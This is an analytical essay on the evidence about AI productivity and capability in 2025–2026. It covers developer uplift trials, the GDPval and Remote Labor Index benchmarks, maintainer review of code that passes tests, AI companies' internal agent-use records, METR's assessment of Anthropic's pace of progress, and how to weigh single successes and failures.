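Becker and colleagues wrote that their trial did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers or people in other jobs, or that later AI would fail to help these same developers. Many people drew such conclusions anyway. In July 2026, more than a year after the trial, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) said in its headline that AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%. The figure is slightly wrong even for the developers in the trial, because taking 19% more time means finishing 16% fewer tasks per hour. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* makes a similarly broad claim in its title, though the article says that the result applies to familiar projects.

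AI enthusiasts also made mistakes. According to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), those who disliked the result dismissed the method as garbage, although few earlier studies had been as careful. Some posts then presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that METR itself called those data too compromised to rely on.

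Thomas, who is sceptical of AI coding, admits to having cited METR's 19% slowdown too often, but he overcorrects by treating the tasks that developers held back as a reason to discard it. METR reported that problem in its follow-up study, which probably underestimates the speed-up as a result. METR's post about the follow-up still cites the 2025 slowdown as a finding about the tools of that time.

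## Real work graded by experts

Most paid work has no answer key. A program can check whether code passes tests, but not whether a sales presentation is persuasive or a floor plan is good enough to give to a builder. Some researchers therefore give models jobs that people do for pay and ask qualified people to judge the results. This design measures what the model delivers by itself, whereas uplift trials measure what a person achieves with AI.

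Two benchmarks of this kind appeared about a month apart in autumn 2025. Someone who read only the first might conclude that AI was close to matching experienced professionals, while someone who read only the second might conclude that it could do almost none of their work.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came first. It covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a detailed request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets, photos or audio, and the professional's finished work. Human experts graded the models' work on a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The median task in this subset takes five hours,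 by the professionals' own estimates.

The graders worked in the same occupation as the task's writer. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI built the test and a competitor's model came top, so favouritism is not much of a worry. But the grading was not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and graders may have recognised other models by their style.

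*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) presented a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The researchers bought finished projects from freelancers, most of them through the platform Upwork, and kept 240 in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. An AI agent receives each project's brief and input files. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. The mean is higher because a few projects took more than 100 hours.

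Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Manus, the best agent at launch, met this standard on six of 240 projects (2.5%).

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' past work in 44 occupations | Projects from freelancers in 23 categories |
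| Tasks graded by people | 220 | 240 |
| Material supplied | Detailed request, usually with files | Brief and input files |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Grading question | Is it better than, as good as or worse than the expert's work? | Would a reasonable client accept it in place of the freelancer's work? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% |

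### How GPT-5 could score 39% and 1.7%

GPT-5 took both tests, so different models cannot explain the gap. The set-ups differed, but both teams gave GPT-5 tools and tuned its prompts.

It is tempting to blame the grading question, but that would make the puzzle worse. On GDPval, perfectly usable work loses if the expert's is better. OpenAI had other experts look again at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of its losing work as bad or catastrophic, meaning unfit for use. They thought 23% was actually better than the human's, which leaves about 48% as acceptable but weaker. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, the unusable share of all its work was at most

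0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 18%

If the graders had only asked whether someone could use the work, GPT-5 would have passed on about four fifths of GDPval tasks, which is even further from 1.7%.

The length of the projects explains some of the gap. GPT-5 and the other models did best on GDPval tasks that take under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily on longer ones. As a rough guess, an 11.5-hour project is equivalent to 2.3 five-hour tasks that must all reach the expert's standard. If GPT-5 manages each with probability 0.39, independently of the others, its chance on the whole project is 0.39^2.3, or about 11%, which is still more than six times its actual score.

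Most of the rest probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects end in video, 3D models or games. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Agents often could not check a video or a 3D scene properly, so they did not notice such mistakes. They succeeded on some projects that resemble GDPval tasks, such as writing reports and coding interactive charts, and on some audio and image work.

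Both results can therefore be true of the same model. GPT-5's work matched or beat the expert's on a bit more than a third of a sample of office tasks, and would have satisfied a client on about one in sixty of a sample of freelance projects. Neither number is the share of all computer work that GPT-5 could do, because the benchmarks don't weight their tasks by how much of each kind of work people do. GDPval's graded set, for example, has five tasks for every occupation, regardless of how many people work in it.

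### What a 39% win rate is worth

OpenAI also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. Suppose the professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task from scratch if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, the professional needed 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the professional. But its win rate was 39%, and if the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the task when the model loses, the whole process takes about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. The model has to win about 28% of the time before trying it saves any time, so GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down.

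If a professional is content with usable work and redoes only the unusable 18%, the expected time is about 186 minutes, less than half of 404. Two managers could therefore try the same model on the same tasks, and one could find it a minor convenience while the other halved the hours. But the formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is up to one in 55 of all its pieces of work, and a single such mistake could outweigh all the time saved.

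### Scores in 2026

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects. (The news site The Decoder gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, and the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had completed 4.17%. The best score had risen about sixfold since the index launched, but the models themselves account for only part of the rise because the newer ones also had stronger scaffolds. Optimists can point to the sixfold rise, and sceptics to the fact that the best agent still fails on 84% of projects.

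GDPval's more recent scores are harder to interpret. Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 as the leader in June on a version called GDPval-AA, with an Elo rating of 1932. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of 10 to 1 that graders will prefer the higher-rated model's work in a direct comparison. The rating shows that graders preferred Fable 5's work to that of other models, but not how often the work was as good as a human expert's, so it isn't comparable to the 47.6% from 2025.

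Whether such scores rise gradually or in leaps matters to people whose jobs are at stake. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reported in April that AI had improved quickly but smoothly across thousands of real-world tasks, in a "rising tide", and that sudden gains, or "crashing waves", were the exception. The difference depends on how strongly success varies with task length, which is b in METR's formula. If a model succeeds at a task half the time and its time horizon then grows tenfold, its success rate on that task rises to 91% with b = 1 but only to 61% with b = 0.2. With the lower b, improvement is spread thinly over short and long tasks alike.

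The MIT announcement gives no success rates or explanation of how the team judged the work, so it should count for less than the two benchmarks. Even if it is right, a steady rise in quality can look like a leap when clients either accept or reject work, because many projects may be just short of acceptable and then pass at about the same time. The announcement also cites a failure rate of more than 95% for AI on freelance projects, which was out of date three months later.

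### Code that passes tests but not review

Software has automatic tests, so researchers can check how well test results agree with expert judgment. METR (2026) reported on 10 March that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

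Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder. According to daily.dev's summary of the results, the share of changes they would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR adjusted for this using human-written changes as a baseline. After the adjustment, the agents did about half as well as their benchmark scores suggested. By that estimate, a model with a score of 60% would get about 30% of its changes accepted.

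Some rejected changes had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the project, and some did not do what they were supposed to do. A maintainer may be able to fix a badly named variable in a minute, but a change that doesn't work may be useless. METR points out that a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the code, whereas the agents had only one try. For that reason, METR does not call the result a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

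OpenAI had found that some SWE-bench tests reject correct solutions, and METR found that the tests also pass work that a project's maintainers would reject. The first error lowers scores and the second raises them, but they don't usefully cancel out because they concern different tasks and different kinds of quality. Agents also seem to have improved more slowly by the maintainers' judgment than on the benchmark. With only four reviewers and three projects, the evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two measures.

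### Tasks that call for judgement

Even a maintainer reviewing code has a fairly clear idea of what the change should do, whereas part of the work in research is deciding what is worth doing. METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5, tested in June 2026, solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the model judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

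By September, METR was using a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) used both to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, though it relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included the two judgement tasks mentioned earlier. Press reports about the first, designing new AI evaluations, are confusing. Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. But it also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both findings and says that no design was good enough for METR to use.

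Both statements can be true if a design can clear METR's bar and still need more work before researchers would use it. The reports quote METR on the bar but only paraphrase its verdict on usefulness, so the statement about the bar is more reliable. It suggests the best models improved considerably in a year and are now close to the standard METR set. A reader who saw only "not one was useful" would think the models had made no progress.

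Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, but this result is harder to interpret than a failed software test because scores in philosophy can only be checked against other people's opinions. A model that disagrees with the human scores is probably wrong most of the time, but it may sometimes be right.

Faisal notes that METR had few such tasks and mostly estimated how long people would take to do the new suite's tasks. Matt Putz of METR said tasks like these are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The results therefore cannot support a doubling time like the one for checkable tasks.

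### How far to trust the graders

Experts often disagree about good work. On GDPval, two graders agreed 71% of the time. If each grader independently gives the right verdict with probability r, two graders agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

This equals 0.71 when r is about 0.82. Ignoring ties, a model whose work was always worse than the expert's would still win about 18% of comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only about 82%. Such errors pull scores towards 50%, so they hardly affect the 47.6% score but would hide much of the progress near the top. This calculation is too simple, because GPT-4o's score of 12.5% is below 18%. Graders evidently make fewer mistakes when the work is clearly bad.

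The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but they rejected almost everything. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. They also rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success, which mattered because a few wrong acceptances could double a score.

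With so few tasks, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Six successes in 240 projects are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 5%, and Fable 5's 15.8% is compatible with a rate of about 12% to 21%. Fable 5 is therefore clearly better at these projects than the agents of 2025. But at launch Manus succeeded on only one more project than either Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too small a difference to rank them. GDPval's score for each occupation is based on only five tasks.

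Both benchmarks also make the work easier than it would be in an office. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job, though they expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need teamwork or conversations with the client. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge. The need for such knowledge made AI less helpful to the developers in METR's 2025 trial. When OpenAI cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, as employees constantly have to do.

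Careful grading also takes a lot of time. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and each took over an hour, which adds up to about 2,000 hours per model, or a year's work for one person. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader that is much cheaper and agrees with human experts 66% of the time, but the company recommends human graders where possible. An evaluation for the Remote Labor Index took only 11.4 minutes on average. That is long enough to notice an empty file or an eight-second video, but perhaps not to find a wrong measurement in an otherwise good set of architectural drawings. As agents stop making obvious mistakes, evaluators will need more time for each evaluation, or they will start accepting work that a client would later send back.

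Developers have often released better models by the time people finish grading. METR's study of maintainers came out in March 2026 and covered no agent from that year. The July results for the Remote Labor Index came before GPT-6 Astra. People who quote these scores in December 2026 as the limit of current AI are therefore describing older systems. Others assume that the newest models do much better on the same work, which is probably true, but there are no grades yet to confirm it.

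## Records of AI use inside AI companies

AI companies have newer evidence than the graders do, because they record their staff's daily use of agents, including agents built on models not yet available outside the company. The tasks come from the staff's own work rather than being chosen because a program could score them, and the agent has to cope with whatever vague instructions and half-finished code the researcher gives it. The records can also show which jobs people trust an agent with and how often they have to step in, which no test measures.

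A test gives every model the same tasks, but people who work with agents keep changing what they ask for. The company also decides what counts as a success and which figures to publish.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published detailed figures on 6 September 2026 in the post announcing its automated research intern. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, across agents running in parallel. By October, researchers were averaging 5.7 agent-workdays a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

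Running time is a poor measure of output. Eight hours spent on a bad idea count as a full workday, and an agent that learns to do a job in half the time is credited with half as much work. OpenAI's count of experiments is also hard to interpret, because researchers ran more in August than in any month since January 2025 but also had much more computing power. A drop in requests for technical support is more informative. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions.

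OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed. For the September post, it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, sorted tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For the 18 November post, it used an updated method and counted only successes without human intervention. The first two rows below show the results, as reported by EconoTimes.

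| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows come from fitting METR's success curve to the first two rows, treating each band as a single task length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours). By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its tests. The 80% horizon barely changed, but it is a much weaker estimate because it lies far outside the two bands.

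OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could matter a lot, because agents' unaided success from August to mid-October was 79% on monitoring training runs but only 25% on writing inference and serving code. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, with a share w going to monitoring. The average success rate is then

S = 0.79w + 0.25(1 − w)

If w rises from 20% to 60%, S rises from 36% to 57% without any agent getting better. This 21-point increase is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

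Changes in delegation can also hide progress. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, and a researcher who gives each better agent a harder job may see the same success rate for months. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem. Some of the rise is probably real, because METR's tests also show fast improvement and don't depend on what researchers choose to delegate. But the 46% success rate covers only tasks that people chose to give to agents, and nobody knows how often agents would succeed on the rest.

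The classifier's mistakes matter less for success rates near 50%. If it mislabels a tenth of successes and a tenth of failures, the measured rate is 0.1 + 0.8p when the true rate is p. A true rate of 46% would then be measured as 47%, but a true rate of 90% would be measured as 82%. Such random errors make very reliable agents look less reliable than they are.

OpenAI also had an interest in the results, because it had promised an automated research intern by September 2026 and then used its own measurements to decide that it had kept the promise. But it published less flattering findings as well. The Rundown AI reports that researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, though they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

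In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive, well below the threefold speed-up that technical workers reported to METR in early 2026. The question was hypothetical, but respondents had to weigh agents against something they valued.

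News reports dropped some of the detail. Fortune (2026) wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help, while OpenAI had written that one team had stopped and others had seen attendance fall. Fortune also wrote that the four-to-eight-hour tasks took agents that long, but OpenAI meant the time a human would need.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026. The company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational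 investment.

In an interview The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The term here means AI that helps build its successors.

The two statements could both be true. AI could do a large share of the work behind each new model while progress stays at its old pace, if improvements are getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But if the recent gains include Argon's, the lab has explained the same result in two ways. The October statement deserves more weight because measurements supported it, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI had contributed.

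### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has published several figures about its own use of AI, but they are hard to compare with OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. Engineers were also merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, though Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

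METR had much better access to Anthropic than the public did. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees working inside the company. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

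Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) led its report with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

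The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

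Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks and so inflates its index scores.

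METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, if progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, an overall speedup of 1.3 times would give a multiplier of about 1.2, and a speedup of 3 times would give about 2.1.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts, so readers cannot judge what might slow progress.

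### Why people with the documents were unsure

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company was also hiring while its agents improved, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Progress may also have been unusually slow just before then, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

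Anthropic's public and private documents differed as well. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

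A small difference in estimates of how fast AI is improving can decide whether a company is judged to have crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed this threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Two people who estimate current progress at 1.9 and 2.1 times the earlier rate nearly agree about how fast AI is improving, but they will give opposite answers about whether the threshold has been met.

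Staff also reported, in informal polls that they answered with emoji, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, argues that this could be consistent with progress only twice as fast. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace without more compute requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, which need compute too. In Cotra's simple model,

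R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

where R is the rate at which researchers find better methods, L is effective labour, C is the compute for experiments and a is the weight of labour. With a = 0.5 and C unchanged, making R two to three times as large takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then raises this to about ten, because the easiest improvements go first.

The result depends heavily on a. With a = 0.7, the same speed-up needs only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour, before any allowance for harder problems. The match between Cotra's estimate of ten and the staff's estimate of twelve is therefore weak evidence for either. In an earlier review of another Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) gave the answers little weight because of the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging such things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more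 productive* had already expressed doubt about a claimed fourfold gain, if that meant AI was as useful as staff doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

Readers' reactions to the redacted report depended on their earlier beliefs. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the doubling, but was surprised that METR's team had not expected it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make this argument much harder to believe.

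### Naam's comparison

Naam used the companies' own records to argue that benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam first converted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon at 80% success. Naam then used OpenAI's and Google's published data on daily work to work out the length of task their agents complete 80% of the time, and divided the first figure by the second.

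For matched models, the horizon from benchmarks is 33 times the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times that from Google's. For the best models of 1 September, Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons in daily work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The fit above to OpenAI's October figures gives 16 minutes, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data is reasonable.

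The larger ratios are less convincing. Naam had to infer the 26.7-hour figure because METR's original chart stopped in May. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported the day before Naam's post was for 50% success. METR's 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, so the 80% horizon here would be about 4.5 to 7 hours. That is roughly 22 to 34 times OpenAI's figure and 30 to 45 times Google's, about the same as the ratios for matched models.

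One of the three objections to the comparison that Naam discusses is that the index may not be the right measure. The conversion to hours is fragile, because METR's horizons grow exponentially while the index rises in nearly a straight line, so a modest error in a score becomes a large error in hours. The 80% horizons are also uncertain. According to the statistical critique mentioned earlier, METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If so, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

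Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could help explain why the gap for the September frontier is about four times the gap for matched models. It can't explain the matched gap, because Naam measures that by comparing each company's work with the benchmark level of the models it was using. It is unclear whether Anthropic's agents do better in daily work. Anthropic's success rate is 76%, against OpenAI's 35% or 46%, but nobody can convert the 76% into a horizon without knowing how long the tasks were or how much help Claude had.

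The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask for a fix to a bug that doesn't exist, or forget to give the agent access to a file it needs. METR removes such tasks from its tests when it finds them, but they stay in a company's records as failures. If more than a fifth of logged tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot reach an 80% success rate at any task length. The table shows what OpenAI's October figures would imply if a fixed share of tasks in both bands were impossible.

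| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the others | 80% horizon on the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3 hours 31 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 50% | 8 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours 29 minutes |

If 15% of tasks were impossible, the gap would be halved, and if 30% were, it would fall to about a fifth. Closing most of the gap would require about 50% to be impossible, which is hard to believe given that the researchers use agents all day. Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those can be impossible.

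### Unaided at work and solvable in a test

Naam's comparison also equates two kinds of success. In a test, an agent works alone until it finishes or runs out of budget. At work, a researcher who sees the agent going wrong will correct it after five minutes, because sending a short message is quicker than waiting an hour. OpenAI's October figures count that task as not finished unaided, even if the agent would have recovered by itself.

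In its September post, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that agents finished more than 70% of these tasks in total, with or without help. The share needing help has probably fallen as agents improved, so the total may be lower. But a manager who is happy to answer an agent's questions could find it about twice as useful on long tasks as they would expect from the 35% rate.

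METR and OpenAI may also be measuring hours differently. METR's task lengths come from skilled people who mostly had not seen the task before, while much of the work at OpenAI is on code that its researchers know well. OpenAI described its estimate only as the time a human would take. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. If OpenAI had its own researchers in mind, a 12-minute job could take a contractor between one and 3.6 hours at that ratio. That difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

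These corrections overlap and some are guesses, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. But they are large enough that a gap of 33 doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. Naam is right that a horizon from a test is a bad guide to how long a job someone at OpenAI can hand over and expect to get back finished four times out of five, as the gap shows. Anyone who uses the chart to predict how AI will do in an ordinary office should take the gap seriously.

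Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast from June to October. The fit to OpenAI's figures suggests that measured growth depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Between March and October, the 80% horizon grew by about a quarter, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Either agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable, or the records contain many tasks that no agent could finish. Only the companies can read a sample of the failures to find out which.

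### Who can see the evidence

Naam's case rests almost entirely on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic's reason for withholding details has some merit, because explaining how to speed up AI research would help its competitors speed up too. But that reason applies much less to a table of success rates by task length, such as the one OpenAI has published.

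Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. More people could then check the company's claims, though everyone else would still have to trust the evaluators' summaries.

On 4 December, Anthropic also published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI had done the same in November. Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data, and that loss does not depend on the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Outsiders can now compare how quickly the two companies' base models improved, but they can't tell from this data whether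 Claude finishes a four-hour job unaided more often than OpenAI's agents do.

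## Single successes, single failures and personal experience

Most people never see a company's records or an evaluator's report, so they judge AI by their own recent experience and by cases they hear about from others. An optimist can point to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until an Anthropic employee proved it with Claude in November 2026. A sceptic can point to a model that got a simple sum wrong. Both cases are real, so checking the facts won't settle the disagreement.

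### What one case can prove

A verified success shows that an AI system can do a task, and a verified failure shows that it is unreliable under one set-up, but neither shows how often the system succeeds. Suppose someone chooses a task in advance and has the system try it once. If it succeeds, its success rate could still be as low as 5%, since a system with that rate would pass one such test in 20. If it fails, the rate could be as high as 95% for the same reason.

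Most cases that people hear about are weaker evidence than that, because someone picked them after seeing the result. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two tasks with an AI and post only surprising outcomes. If the AI succeeds at the first task 1% of the time and at the second 99% of the time, there will be about ten posts showing a success at the first and about ten showing a failure at the second. Someone who reads them all may well conclude that the AI is better at the first task.

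In practice, people post some of each. If the success rate is p, and people post successes with probability a and failures with probability b, the share of posts that report a success is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The table shows this share when people are 100 times as likely to post one outcome as the other.

| True success rate | Share of posts reporting success, if people favour successes | Share of posts reporting success, if people favour failures |
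|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 8% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 50% |

As models improve at a task, their failures also become more surprising and their successes less so, which makes people more likely to post the failures. Half of the posts could therefore report failures whether models fail 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so a steady supply of embarrassing screenshots is poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

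### Who and what produced the mathematics results

The strongest evidence that AI systems can do something at all comes from the mathematics of autumn 2026, because a computer can check every step of a proof. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of it in Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

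Nobody could check the proof by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

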